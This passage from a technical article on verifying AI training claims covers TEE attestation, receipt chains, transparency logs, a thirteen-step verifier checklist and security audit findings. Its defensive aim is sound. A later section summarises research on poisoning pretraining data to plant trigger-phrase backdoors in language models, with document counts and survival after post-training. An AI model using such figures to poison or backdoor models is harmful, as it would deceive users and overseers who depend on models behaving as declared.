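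An evaluation that never enters the chain leaves even less trace. The developer can run the harness 20 times with different random seeds and issue a receipt for only the best result. The three 4-bit scores above differ from their average by about two points. With that much variation, the best of 20 runs would on average be nearly four points too high, though this is a rough estimate based on three runs. The withheld runs leave no gap in the graph, because no later step uses their scores. Guo and colleagues say that a withheld record can be detected from the gap it leaves, but this applies to training steps, whose outputs later steps need.

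Receipts can also disappear by accident. If a program reports success before it has written the receipt to disk, a crash before the write finishes destroys the only copy. Beshane found that waiting for the disk raised the typical delay per record from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The extra delay matters for a service that answers thousands of requests per second, but not for a program that issues one receipt after four weeks of training.

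### Logs, anchors and expected counts

The simplest protection is to give the latest receipt's hash to somebody the developer doesn't control. If a newspaper or a public timestamping service publishes H(R6), the developer can't later alter any of the six receipts or claim that the chain ended at R4. But a verifier can't tell from this anchor whether the developer has anchored a different chain elsewhere.

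A transparency log makes second chains easier to find because everyone looks in the same place. It is a public, append-only Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs the current size and root. The log returns an inclusion proof for each receipt, and consistency proofs show that entries have only been added to the log. If verifiers accept only logged receipts, the developer has to log both branches, and anyone can search for receipts with H(R3) in the `prev` field. If a search finds two, the regulator knows to ask the developer about them. Two such receipts aren't proof of dishonesty, since a developer may openly tune one base model for two purposes.

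A dishonest log operator could show different trees to different readers. Readers can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received, or they can rely on independent witnesses to compare them. Atlas assumes that the log is trustworthy and expects both model vendors and independent parties to run such logs. A log that the developer runs alone adds little assurance unless outsiders keep copies of its roots.

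Nobody can discover an unsubmitted receipt by checking a log, as Tsyrulnikov notes. For steps with a useful output, the program could enforce submission by keeping the new weights encrypted until it has checked the log's proof that it includes the receipt. The developer could then not use the model without a public record of how it was made.

Evaluations need a different remedy, because the developer may want to withhold a score. Zhu and Chang have the evaluator sign a list of all planned runs before the first one starts. In their test, the list had 30 runs and a public timestamp fixed its date. When they withheld one of the 30 final receipts, the verifier reported coverage as inconclusive. Keeping the receipts added 0.021% to the time the model took. In the running example, R1 could include a plan with one training run, one fine-tuning run and three evaluations with stated seeds. A chain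 that stopped at R4 would then be visibly incomplete. Numbering the receipts is a weaker safeguard than signing a plan. A gap in the numbers suggests that something is missing, but in Tsyrulnikov's format the program assigns the numbers itself and resets the count after a restart.

A plan covers only the runs that the developer discloses. In Zhu and Chang's prototype, a single operator held all the local roles and could have rehearsed the whole experiment in private. Any developer who has both the weights and the test set can do the same. The enclave design of Schnabl and colleagues can prevent this if the auditor keeps the test questions secret. The auditor must then supply the questions again for each attempt, so it knows how many attempts there were. The developer can still stop a result from leaving the enclave, because the design doesn't defend against blocked communication, but the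 auditor would notice that the result was missing.

### Which existing designs cover training

Atlas comes closest to the chain described here. Its design covers data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. The prototype uses Intel TDX, writes its records in C2PA's format and stores them in an extended version of Rekor, an open-source transparency log for signed software. In preliminary tests, the training overhead stayed below 8%. The prototype doesn't attest the GPU, and Spoczynski and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning existing models: the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. The log makes undeclared inputs detectable, as they say, if those inputs pass through the monitored pipeline, but it can't detect work the developer does on another machine.

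VerifiableFL records training in more detail than Atlas, with a separate record for each task in each round, but it only covers federated learning. Its full design needs changes to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues couldn't make, so the prototype uses a virtual TPM instead.

Most proposals for a standard format cover the use of finished models. Several are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expire after six months unless renewed. Tsyrulnikov's draft defines a receipt for one answer from one model inside a TEE. It supports Nitro and TDX but leaves GPU evidence and receipt chaining to later versions. Chueayen's *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026) defines a smaller record of whether a system allowed or blocked a request. It requires no trusted hardware and includes the model's name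 but not its hash. An optional field holds the previous receipt's hash, though Chueayen warns that an issuer can still leave out a decision.

Two other drafts include training in their stated scope. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes signed evidence that runs from the training data through quantisation to each answer. The *Reilly Sentinel Protocol (RSP)*, also an individual proposal at the IETF, describes receipts for datasets, training jobs, checkpoints, fine-tuning and evaluations, with timestamps on a blockchain.

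TRACE has the most industry support. OPAQUE (2026), a confidential-computing company, announced on 25 August that it was contributing the specification to the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Intel and Microsoft among the founding collaborators. A TRACE record covers what software ran, which policies applied, what classes of data were involved and which tools an AI agent used. The format is open to "other confidential workloads", which might include a training job, but the announcement doesn't mention training runs.

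| Design | Status | What it records | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (Spoczynski and colleagues) | research prototype | every pipeline step | yes, tested on fine-tuning |
| VerifiableFL (Guo and colleagues) | research prototype | every task in every round | yes, federated only |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | research prototype | quantisation, evaluation, answers | no |
| AIR (Tsyrulnikov) | draft of July 2026, expires 6 January 2027 | one model answer | no |
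| Enforcement receipts (Chueayen) | draft of August 2026, expires 9 February 2027 | one decision on a request | no |
| Lifecycle attestation (Sharif) | draft of March 2026, expiry date 2 October 2026 | training data to answers | in its stated scope |
| RSP (IETF) | individual draft | datasets to answers | in its stated scope |
| TRACE (OPAQUE) | open specification, announced August 2026 | agents and other workloads in operation | not mentioned |

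The formats for finished models can still extend a training chain. An AIR receipt contains the hash of the model that gave the answer. If that hash equals `h_release`, and both programs hashed the files the same way, the artifact link runs from a single answer through R6, R4, R3 and R2 to the published corpus. The word "receipt" can cause confusion when formats are combined. In SCITT, a supply-chain transparency framework that TRACE builds on, a "receipt" is the log's proof that it has included a statement, and the signed record of the step has another name.

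## The verifier's checks, in order

The developer gives the verifier six receipts, along with the quotes, GPU tokens, measurement logs and corpus manifest. Tsyrulnikov warns that a receipt is only evidence, and doesn't establish that the work took place in a TEE until a verifier has appraised the hardware evidence behind it.

The order of the checks matters because most of them rely on values that an earlier check has authenticated. The verifier can't trust a launch measurement before confirming that real hardware signed it, or the input hashes before confirming which program calculated them. Where a check needs an outside reference value, the developer should never be the only source of that value. The list is written for Intel TDX.

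1. Compare the corpus hash in the evidence with `h_corpus` from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a transparency-log entry from before the run. If the corpus is public, also recompute the hash from the shards and the manifest. A verifier who skips this check could accept a run on some other corpus whose hash the developer sent along with the receipts.
2. Trace the signature on each quote to Intel's root certificate, obtained from Intel, and confirm that the signing key belongs to Intel's own quoting enclave. Otherwise a developer with no TEE at all could write a quote by hand.
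3. Compare the certificates with Intel's revocation lists, and the firmware versions with its list of current ones. Otherwise a quote signed with a stolen key could pass, as could a run on firmware with known security holes.
4. Confirm that every debug flag in the quote is zero, as Intel's specification requires. In debug mode the host can read and change the virtual machine's memory, so a developer could alter the data during the run and still present a genuine quote.
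5. Compare the launch measurement with one that the verifier, or a reviewer it trusts, has calculated from source code it has read. Otherwise the developer could run a program that trains on the undeclared shard D5 but reports only the hash of D1 to D4.
6. Replay the log of software that loaded after launch, compare the result with the run-time registers in the quote, and compare each entry with the approved software. The approved values come from the same review as the launch measurement. Otherwise an approved image could load an unapproved training program.
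7. Verify the GPU token's signature and compare its measurements with NVIDIA's published values. Then confirm that the signed record contains the token's hash and that the reviewed code trains only on the GPU with which it set up an encrypted session. Otherwise the developer could submit one GPU's token and train on another.
8. Find the challenge in the quote and establish when the program could have received it, using the verifier's own records or a log's signed timestamp. Otherwise the developer could pass off an old run as one that followed the publication of `h_corpus`.
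9. Recompute the report data from the published values and compare it with the quote. If the program signs receipts with its own key, recompute `r_key` and use the key to check each receipt's signature. This needs no outside reference value, because the check is whether two parts of the evidence belong together. Without it, the developer could put a genuine quote beside an invented receipt.
10. Compare the input hashes with the published ones, starting with `h_corpus` in R2 and `m_tokens` in R3, and reject any input that the developer didn't declare. Otherwise a run that openly recorded D5 among its inputs would pass.
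11. Match each intermediate input to an output of an earlier receipt. Here too, both values come from the evidence. Otherwise the developer could fine-tune a different base model from the one in R3.
12. Compare the hash of the last receipt with the log, and the receipts with the list of runs that the developer registered in advance. Otherwise the developer could leave out a bad evaluation or show somebody else a different chain.
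13. Hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with `h_release` in R6. Otherwise all the evidence could be sound and describe a different model.

Software can do most of these checks, but the fifth depends on somebody having read the code. In *They don't care about this*, a study of how developers build TEE software, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that most users lack the time and skill to do this. They suggest that a few experts read the code and publish the resulting reference values for everyone else.

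### The signature, the firmware and the debug flags

Deployed software has skipped even the signature check. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists missing verification of the attestation and of the VCEK signature as a high-severity vulnerability. An AMD processor signs its attestation reports with the VCEK.

A verifier can also check a quote's signature without properly checking who signed it. Phala Network, a company that hosts applications in TEEs, develops open-source software for this purpose called dstack, and its library dcap-qvl verifies Intel quotes. According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), an outside researcher reported in January 2026 that the library didn't require a check of the quoting enclave's identity, so a verifier could have accepted a quote signed by an unauthorised enclave.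 Phala classed the flaw as critical, fixed it, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) had recommended a dedicated audit of that library about seven months earlier. The auditors had already noticed that it didn't look for revoked certificates, although Intel's documentation includes this among the minimum checks. Intel's list at the time contained certificates revoked because of a key compromise. zkSecurity rated the omission as low severity. It is more serious for a training claim, because the developer who controls the machine is also the party that would gain most from forging a quote.

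Verifiers have made different mistakes with firmware status. WhatsApp runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs, and its system trusted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An attacker with an old, vulnerable version could have reported a newer one. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, now checks the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD. Dstack's verifier obtained the firmware status but only displayed it, so outdated or revoked firmware wasn't rejected unless the application's developer added a rule.

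Firmware that was current during a training run may have proved vulnerable by the time a verifier examines the run years later. Revocation lists also expire quickly. The one zkSecurity downloaded was dated 12 June 2025, with the next update due a month later. The developer should store the lists from the time of the run alongside the quote. The verifier needs to know the status on the date of the run, which the eighth check helps to establish, and whether Intel has disclosed a relevant flaw since then.

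The debug check has also had a minor bug. Intel's specification requires a whole byte of flags to be zero, but dcap-qvl tested only one bit. zkSecurity concluded that nobody could exploit this yet because the other bits had no function, though a later processor update could have given them one.

### When a matching launch measurement means little

The launch measurement is the check that most easily becomes a formality. Suppose the developer's website lists a long hexadecimal number as the measurement of "Trainer 2.0", and the quote contains the same number. The match shows that the machine started the image the developer listed, but not what that image does. If Trainer 2.0 reads D5 and leaves it out of the multiset hash, the numbers still match, because both are measurements of the same image.

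Chantasantitam and colleagues have the verifier obtain reference values for the virtual machine image, the TDX module and the GPU from Intel and NVIDIA. But those companies wouldn't normally know the measurement of a virtual machine image that the developer built for training, so that value has to come from someone who has read the image's source code and can connect the code to the hash.

Few projects make this possible. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 TEE deployments from cloud marketplaces and a list of open-source projects. Adding up their figures for each kind of hardware gives the following totals:

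| What the project published | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Neither source code nor a reference value | 22 |
| A reference value only | 7 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| Both | 27 |

The seven deployments with only a reference value are in the same position as Trainer 2.0. Of the 27 that published both, Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the measurement for ten, which is 9% of all the deployments. They reproduced seven from public documentation and three with the developers' help. They could not reproduce the measurement for any of the three TDX deployments, though three is too few to say much about TDX in general.

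### Rebuilding the image from source

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same image, byte for byte. The verifier of the running example could then obtain its own reference value:

1. Download the exact version of the source code that the reviewer read.
2. Install the compiler and libraries, and compare their hashes with those in the build instructions.
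3. Build the virtual machine image.
4. Calculate the launch measurement and run-time register values that this image should produce.
5. Compare them with the quote.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) applies this method to two programs that must verify each other. Each program rebuilds the other from source and calculates the reference value itself, so neither depends on a published list. The verifier doesn't need special hardware for the fourth step. zkSecurity describes a tool that calculates the expected register values for dstack on a machine without TDX.

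The obstacles Wilde and colleagues found were mostly mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework gave the right measurement only after its developers disclosed the folder where they had compiled it. Gramine, the software layer that Laminator uses to run Python in an enclave, gave a different measurement when built on the documented operating system, because its developers had built the official release on another one. Enclave versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generate a new certificate during every build and include it in the measurement, so no outsider can reproduce that measurement.

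Three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds, such as Nix, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that didn't specify a build system. The difference may partly reflect which teams choose such tools, but it suggests the problem is solvable. The larger obstacle may be motivation, since ten of the 12 developers interviewed said they didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility.

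A partial match is hard to interpret. For one TDX system, Wilde and colleagues reproduced the launch measurement and one of the four run-time registers, but the other three differed from those of the official release. The system's developers didn't reply. The cause might have been incomplete instructions or different software, and the hashes don't show which. A verifier in this position shouldn't accuse the developer of cheating, but it has no grounds to report a pass either.

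Even a perfect match only connects the image to its source code, which may be unsafe. zkSecurity found that dstack used virtual firmware in a configuration that trusts the host's management software, which TDX is meant to keep out. The production image also included a program that accepts commands from the host, although the auditors found no direct way to start it without changing the measurements. A verifier could have rebuilt that image exactly and got the right hash. The review must therefore cover the firmware and operating system as well as the training script.

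### Attesting the build instead

Some developers won't publish their training code. An attestable build lets them prove which source code an image came from without showing it to the verifier. In the version that *Attestable Audit* (2026) adopts, a builder program runs in a TEE, hashes the private source code and build settings, compiles the image and measures it. The report data for this step is:

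`H(h_source, h_settings, m_image)`

The verifier receives the three values and checks the builder's quote like any other quote. If `m_image` equals the launch measurement in the training quote, the image came from the source code with hash `h_source`. In *Kettle* (2026), the hardware signs the hash of a provenance document, which ties the finished software to a specific version of its source code. A nonce from the build request fills the rest of the report data field.

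The verifier still needs a reference value for the builder, so *Attestable Audit* requires the builder to be open source and reproducible, or at least to have publicly available binaries. This is easier than making every training image reproducible, since one builder can serve many developers. But a hash of source code that nobody independent has read is no better than the hash on the Trainer 2.0 website, so a reviewer must read the private code under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that its hash is `h_source`.

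### Software that loads after launch

The image records later software in the run-time registers, which it can add to but not reset. For each new event, the hardware updates a register as follows:

`new value = H(old value ‖ event hash)`

The machine also keeps a log of the events. To replay the log, the verifier starts from the register's initial value and applies the formula to each entry in turn. If the result equals the register's value in the quote, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry.

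After a successful replay, the verifier must still compare each entry with the approved software, as in the sixth check, because a log that records unapproved software can also replay correctly. Dstack's verifier had a result called `event_log_verified`, and Phala clarified the documentation because users could mistake a check of the hashes for a check of what the events meant.

The log can also identify the software too loosely. In dstack, the fourth register covers the application, but in 2025 it contained only the hash of a settings file that listed the application's container images (packages that each hold a program and the libraries it needs). The file could refer to an image by a changeable label such as `latest`. Anyone who controlled the image store could replace the program behind the label, and the next start would run the new program with the same measurements. zkSecurity recommended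 requiring each image's hash in the settings file, and Phala Network agreed to make this mandatory for production use.

WhatsApp's system loaded some of its settings after the measurement. According to Trail of Bits, a malicious insider could have used one of these settings to load their own code at start-up while the attestation remained valid. In a training image, the same method could replace the function that hashes the data. The audit found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits advises treating everything the TEE loads as potentially hostile unless the measured boot process covers it.

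In Tsyrulnikov's receipt format, the two TDX registers most likely to identify the application are optional. A verifier that compares only the registers listed in the receipt would accept a receipt that omits these two, and could miss a problem they would have revealed. Tsyrulnikov requires the verifier to decide in advance which registers it needs and to reject a receipt without them.

### GPU evidence and freshness

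Until early 2026, dstack's public verification page displayed GPU evidence without checking NVIDIA's signatures. Phala has since added that check and a nonce. In February, it still listed a start-up check that the GPU is in confidential mode as planned work. Phala's *TCB and Claims*, part of the documentation for its AI service, says that a verified GPU attestation doesn't by itself prove which model ran, and doesn't prove for every provider that the processor was connected to that GPU. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting his processor-only receipts as evidence about the GPU.

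Security specialists disagree about how much freshness matters for a live service. The attestation that WhatsApp's server sent to a user's device originally contained no value from that device, so an attacker who once stole the session keys could have kept replaying the same attestation from a fake server. Trail of Bits treated this as a serious flaw, and Meta now includes a random value from each connection. Phala declined to make a similar change to dstack, arguing that the attacker would first have to extract a key from a protected machine, and that the right response would then be to stop accepting that machine's measurement.

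For a finished training run, replay is less useful to an attacker because the receipt contains the hash of one set of weights. The verifier still needs the date to confirm that the developer published the corpus hash first and to judge the firmware.

### Pass, fail and could not be checked

Sometimes the verifier can't complete a check. Intel's server may be unavailable, the developer may have lost a GPU token, or the training code may be private. If the software can return only "valid" or "invalid", it has to report these cases as one or the other, and a missing value easily ends up as "valid". Dstack's verifier used to return a single value called `is_valid`. Phala deprecated that value in 2026 so that developers using the verifier would have to assess the firmware's status explicitly.

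Each check should instead have three possible outcomes: pass, fail and could not be checked. Phala uses this approach for its claim that the firmware is up to date:

| Evidence about the firmware | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| Up to date | asserted |
| Out of date | refuted |
| Missing | unknown |

Phala tells users to treat "unknown" as not proven. It also labels each claim with its source, so users can tell what the hardware proved from what the provider only stated. Users decide whether to accept outdated firmware.

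The third outcome should never count as a pass, because the developer controls most of the evidence. For example, if the training machine had outdated firmware, the third check would fail when the developer submitted the firmware information. If missing information counted as a pass, the developer could pass that check by withholding it.

The third outcome also shouldn't excuse a developer who fails to supply required evidence. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines a related problem in software that runs AI agents and decides whether each step is complete. When a check can't read a file, either the agent's work or the checking software may be at fault. The paper decides which by who owns the file, as recorded before the run starts. It also treats "there was nothing to check" as a finding about the work, not as an excuse.

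The same rule suits training evidence. The check fails if the agreed procedure requires a GPU token and the developer doesn't supply one. If the developer supplies everything but the verifier can't reach Intel's revocation list, the check is incomplete and the verifier should try again. The customer shouldn't see a pass in either case.

A single overall verdict also leaves out useful information. Suppose the verifier can't complete the GPU check but every other check passes. The evidence may still support the narrower claim that an approved program read the published corpus, but it wouldn't show that a protected GPU did the calculations. Tsyrulnikov requires a verifier to state whether it has checked only the receipt or also the hardware evidence behind it.

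The twelfth check must report separately whether the hashes in the chain match, whether an outside log contains the last receipt, and whether all the planned runs are present. A developer who never used a log could still have a perfect chain. The hashes would then pass, and the other two results would be "could not be checked", or "fail" if the procedure required a log. Bhardwaj and colleagues also use a chained record. Anyone with the folder from a run can confirm that every completed step in it passed a check, but can't tell from the folder whether its owner has another one.

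### Checks that cannot fail

A verifier may run every check on the list and still be unable to detect a fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two kinds of check that allow this. A vacuous check passes when the thing it should examine is absent, and a self-attested check uses a value chosen by the party being checked. They found 47 vacuous checks in software that had passed review and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it recognised only the citation formats in its own reference list, so it never examined invented citations in other formats.

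Both faults could easily occur in training verification. The check "verify every GPU token in the evidence" passes when there are no tokens. Comparing the corpus hash in R2 with a copy from the same email is self-attestation, and so is relying on the field in Tsyrulnikov's receipts that marks a program as running in production mode, because the program fills in that field itself. Tsyrulnikov allows verifiers to use the field only as a reason for rejection. Phala's *Attestation*, a guide for users of its AI service, describes both a public service for verifying quotes and software that users can run themselves. Users who rely on the public service trust the provider's judgement of its own evidence.

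Passing many tests can also create false confidence. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a standard for releasing encrypted model weights only to approved hardware. Its public demonstration runs in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they use made-up root certificates and don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The passing checks show that the protocol's logic works as written, but a buyer still has to test the hardware it intends to use.

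The best way to test a verifier is to give it evidence it should reject. Trail of Bits says that such tests could have caught many of the faults in WhatsApp's system. The tests need to include faults that the verifier's developers did not anticipate. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. They then damaged results in new ways without changing the checks, and 23.3% of these passed.

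### One flawed receipt

Suppose the virtual machine image in the running example is open source and reproducible. After it starts, it downloads the training program as a container image and records that container's hash in the fourth run-time register. Reviewers have approved the container with hash `h_trainer`. The developer replaces it with an altered version, `h_trainer2`, which trains on D5 but leaves it out of the multiset hash. The altered program then signs this receipt for R3:

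- `step`: train
- `inputs`: `m_tokens`, `h_tok`, `h_arch`, `h_config`
- `program`: the launch measurement and the first three run-time registers
- `outputs`: `h_base`
- `quote`: the hash of a genuine TDX quote
- `prev`: H(R2)

All the values in it match, and the altered program has left the fourth register out. The verifier's software gives these results:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
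| 1 | pass | the log contains the same `h_corpus` |
| 2 to 4 | pass | the processor is genuine and up to date, with debug mode off |
| 5 | pass | the developer started the reviewed image |
| 6 | **fail** | the receipt omits a required register, and the log contains `h_trainer2` |
| 7 to 9 | pass | the GPU and the challenge are in order, and the quote matches the program's signing key |
| 10 | pass | the receipt lists `m_tokens`, as expected |
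| 11 to 13 | pass | every link matches, as far as the downloaded file |

The receipt omits the fourth register, but the quote includes it. The verifier replays the log, gets the same value as the quote, and finds `h_trainer2` where the approved list has `h_trainer`. The developer can't hide this by editing the log, because the replayed value would then no longer match the quote.

A verifier that checked only the data hashes would have accepted the model. The tenth check passes because the altered program reported the multiset hash that the verifier expected. Once the sixth check fails, the verifier can't rely on any value the program calculated, including the apparently correct `m_tokens`.

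If the image had recorded only a settings file with the label `trainer:latest`, the replay would have matched and the log would have contained nothing suspicious. The verifier would still have to reject the receipt, because the log wouldn't identify the program that ran. In either case, adding the missing register to the receipt wouldn't help, and the developer would have to train the model again with the approved program.

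## What a passing check leaves unproved about the data

If all thirteen checks pass and the hardware works as its makers describe, the verifier knows that a reviewed program read the records behind `m_tokens` and produced `h_base`, and that the later steps produced `h_release` from `h_base`. This doesn't prove that everything the model learned came from the published corpus.

### Data that arrives by another route

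If a program starts from weights trained on the undeclared shard D5, it can read only D1 to D4 and still release a model influenced by D5. Training from scratch should start from random weights, but the evidence that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for this step doesn't cover the starting weights. The verifier therefore has to confirm from the code that the program generates them and doesn't load them from a file. For fine-tuning, the evidence does include the hashes of the starting model and any adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a model).

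Liu and Sharma give their verifier the actual starting weights. They make no formal claim about these weights, but assume that an inspection would reveal a trainer's attempt to hide unlimited information in them. This assumption is reasonable for random weights, which a verifier can regenerate from a published seed, but hard to defend for an already trained model, because nobody can list a model's training texts by looking at its weights.

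Data can also reach the released model through other models. Developers often build an instruction set by having a stronger model, the teacher, write the answers. The hash `h_instr` fixes those answers but not the teacher's training data. If the teacher trained on D5, its answers can contain facts from D5 even if the file has no passage copied from it. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the answers of the model in training, and the program adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The reward model was usually trained on human ratings, so those ratings affect the released model even though it is never trained on them directly. PAL*M's evidence for fine-tuning has optional fields for an adapter and extra datasets, but none for a teacher or a reward model. A developer who uses one would have to add it to the evidence.

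Data can also enter through the program image. Laminator's enclave measures the files that the developer lists as "trusted". Duddu and colleagues explain that the enclave can also read "allowed" files, whose contents it doesn't check. If the developer lists D5 as an allowed file, the measurement is the same whatever the file contains. Listing D5 as a trusted file would change the measurement, but a reviewer would still have to open the file to learn that it contains training text. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the compiled update program because a program that contained a whole corpus would need no other data.

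The corpus claim therefore holds only if the evidence includes a hash of every input and the verifier can trace each input's history. These conditions also apply to a model built on someone else's weights. In one test of PAL*M, for example, Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on alpaca-cleaned, a public set of about 52,000 instructions and answers.

| Input | What its hash fixes | What remains unknown |
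|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | the exact weights | Meta's training corpus, which Meta hasn't published |
| alpaca-cleaned | the exact records | the training data of the OpenAI model that generated the answers |
| Tokeniser | the exact file | the text from which Meta derived the vocabulary |

The evidence supports the claim that a known program fine-tuned these weights on these records, but not that the finished model learned only from 52,000 records. The verifier could also check Meta's own training if Meta issued receipts for it, but would have to trust Meta about that part of the history if Meta only described its corpus. The proofs that Akgül and colleagues propose have the same limit because they begin from a "public initialization", and downloading public weights doesn't show what data went into them.

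### Why a small omission matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few documents in a very large corpus can do harm. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount.

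An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of a given number of poisoned ones.

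Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Later studies address that question, though none repeats the original experiment. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors did survive clean post-training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Their main results come from poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times the amount that Souly and colleagues needed. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the tokens, or about 500,000, were poisoned.

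A gentler kind of poisoning seems to fade more after instruction tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how far planted public comments shift a model's preference between two named entities. The paper reports that instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. A model's general quality is also a poor warning sign of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If that relation extends to shares as small as a few millionths, the loss would probably be too small to notice.

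A verifier therefore shouldn't tolerate small mismatches, which an exact hash comparison would reject. In a run of 260 billion tokens, a 0.01% allowance would admit 26 million undeclared tokens, about 60 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

Limiting the program's size gives less protection. The poisoned documents would take up a few megabytes, while a container image with PyTorch and its GPU libraries is usually several gigabytes. The program might not even need to store the documents, because the gibberish was random and a few lines of code could produce similar documents from the published corpus after hashing it. Only a review of the code could then reveal the poisoning.

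### Reading a record without learning from it

The program can also do the reverse, hashing a record and then making no use of it. In simplified form, one training update is:

`W_new = W + r × (a1·u1 + a2·u2 + … + an·un)`

W is the current weights and r is the learning rate. For each record i in the batch, `u_i` is the change in the weights that would improve the model's prediction of that record, and `a_i` is the importance that the program gives it. The multiset hash covers the records but not the `a_i` values. If the program sets `a_i` to 0 for every record in D3, the run still reports the expected `m_tokens`, although the model has learned nothing from that shard. Setting `a_i` to 50 for a few records would give them far more influence than the rest, and a negative value would train the model to predict a record less accurately.

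Unequal factors aren't in themselves a sign of cheating. In instruction tuning, programs commonly give the words of the question a factor of 0 so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. The verifier needs the rule for setting the factors, which the hashes of the data don't contain.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. An attestation can confirm that the developer ran a program for differentially private training, but the program may have a bug that breaks the limit. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a verifier can confirm that the trainer used the same update function throughout, but never sees the function. This protects trade secrets, but it means the verifier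 can't tell whether the function ignores D3.

A reviewer should follow each record from the line of code that hashes it to the line that updates the weights, looking for filters and importance factors. Many of these settings are in the configuration file, so the reviewer also has to read the file whose hash is `h_config`. Even a record with full importance may have no measurable effect if the run reads it only once, so evidence that the program trained on a medical textbook doesn't show that the model can answer questions about it.

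### What the hash leaves out about content

A hash identifies bytes but doesn't show where they came from or whether the text they encode is accurate. PAL*M's evidence for a model trained on BookCorpus would be the same whether or not the novelists whose books are in the corpus had agreed to that use. Evidence for a model trained on medical texts would be just as valid if half the dosages in them were wrong.

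Software can measure some properties of a dataset. One of Laminator's enclaves calculates the proportion of women and men in the records and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. This added 0.36% to the running time for a set of census records and 2.05% for a set of face images. But the program only counts labels that somebody else assigned. Akgül and colleagues include licence labels in the dataset manifest and let the developer prove that training respected declared quotas. If the developer's software labelled a copyrighted novel as public domain, the novel would count as public domain in the proof.

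For properties that no program can calculate, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside parties. A certifier signs a statement about a dataset and identifies the dataset by its hash. The certificate might look like this:

`Sign_certifier("licensed for commercial training", h_corpus, version 1, date)`

If the hash in the certificate matches the one in the training evidence, the verifier can conclude that the run used a dataset the certifier considers licensed. Duddu and colleagues give CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, as an example of a certifier. They state that confidence in the licensing claim comes from the certifier, not the TEE. The chip maker's key supports only the claim about the computation.

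The certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The certifier has to calculate `h_corpus` from the files it examined, because a hash supplied by the developer could belong to a different corpus. A certificate can also go out of date, for example when contributors withdraw their consent. The developer will often pay for the certificate, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

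Nobody can read a billion documents, so a certifier will usually examine a sample. If it reads 1,000 documents chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the corpus is faulty, which means almost three million documents in a billion could still be faulty. Sampling is even less useful against deliberate poisoning. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.025% chance of including one, and a sample of a million has a 22% chance. A useful certificate therefore states how the certifier checked the data as well as what it concluded.

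### Showing that a text was not used

Evidence of a single run that read a text is enough to show that a model trained on it, but to show that the model did not train on the text, a developer has to account for every input, because any undeclared file could contain it.

The token fingerprints that Liu and Sharma record allow a search for exact matches. For L consecutive tokens, `t1` to `tL`, the fingerprint is:

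`F = t1·a^(L−1) + t2·a^(L−2) + … + tL, modulo p`

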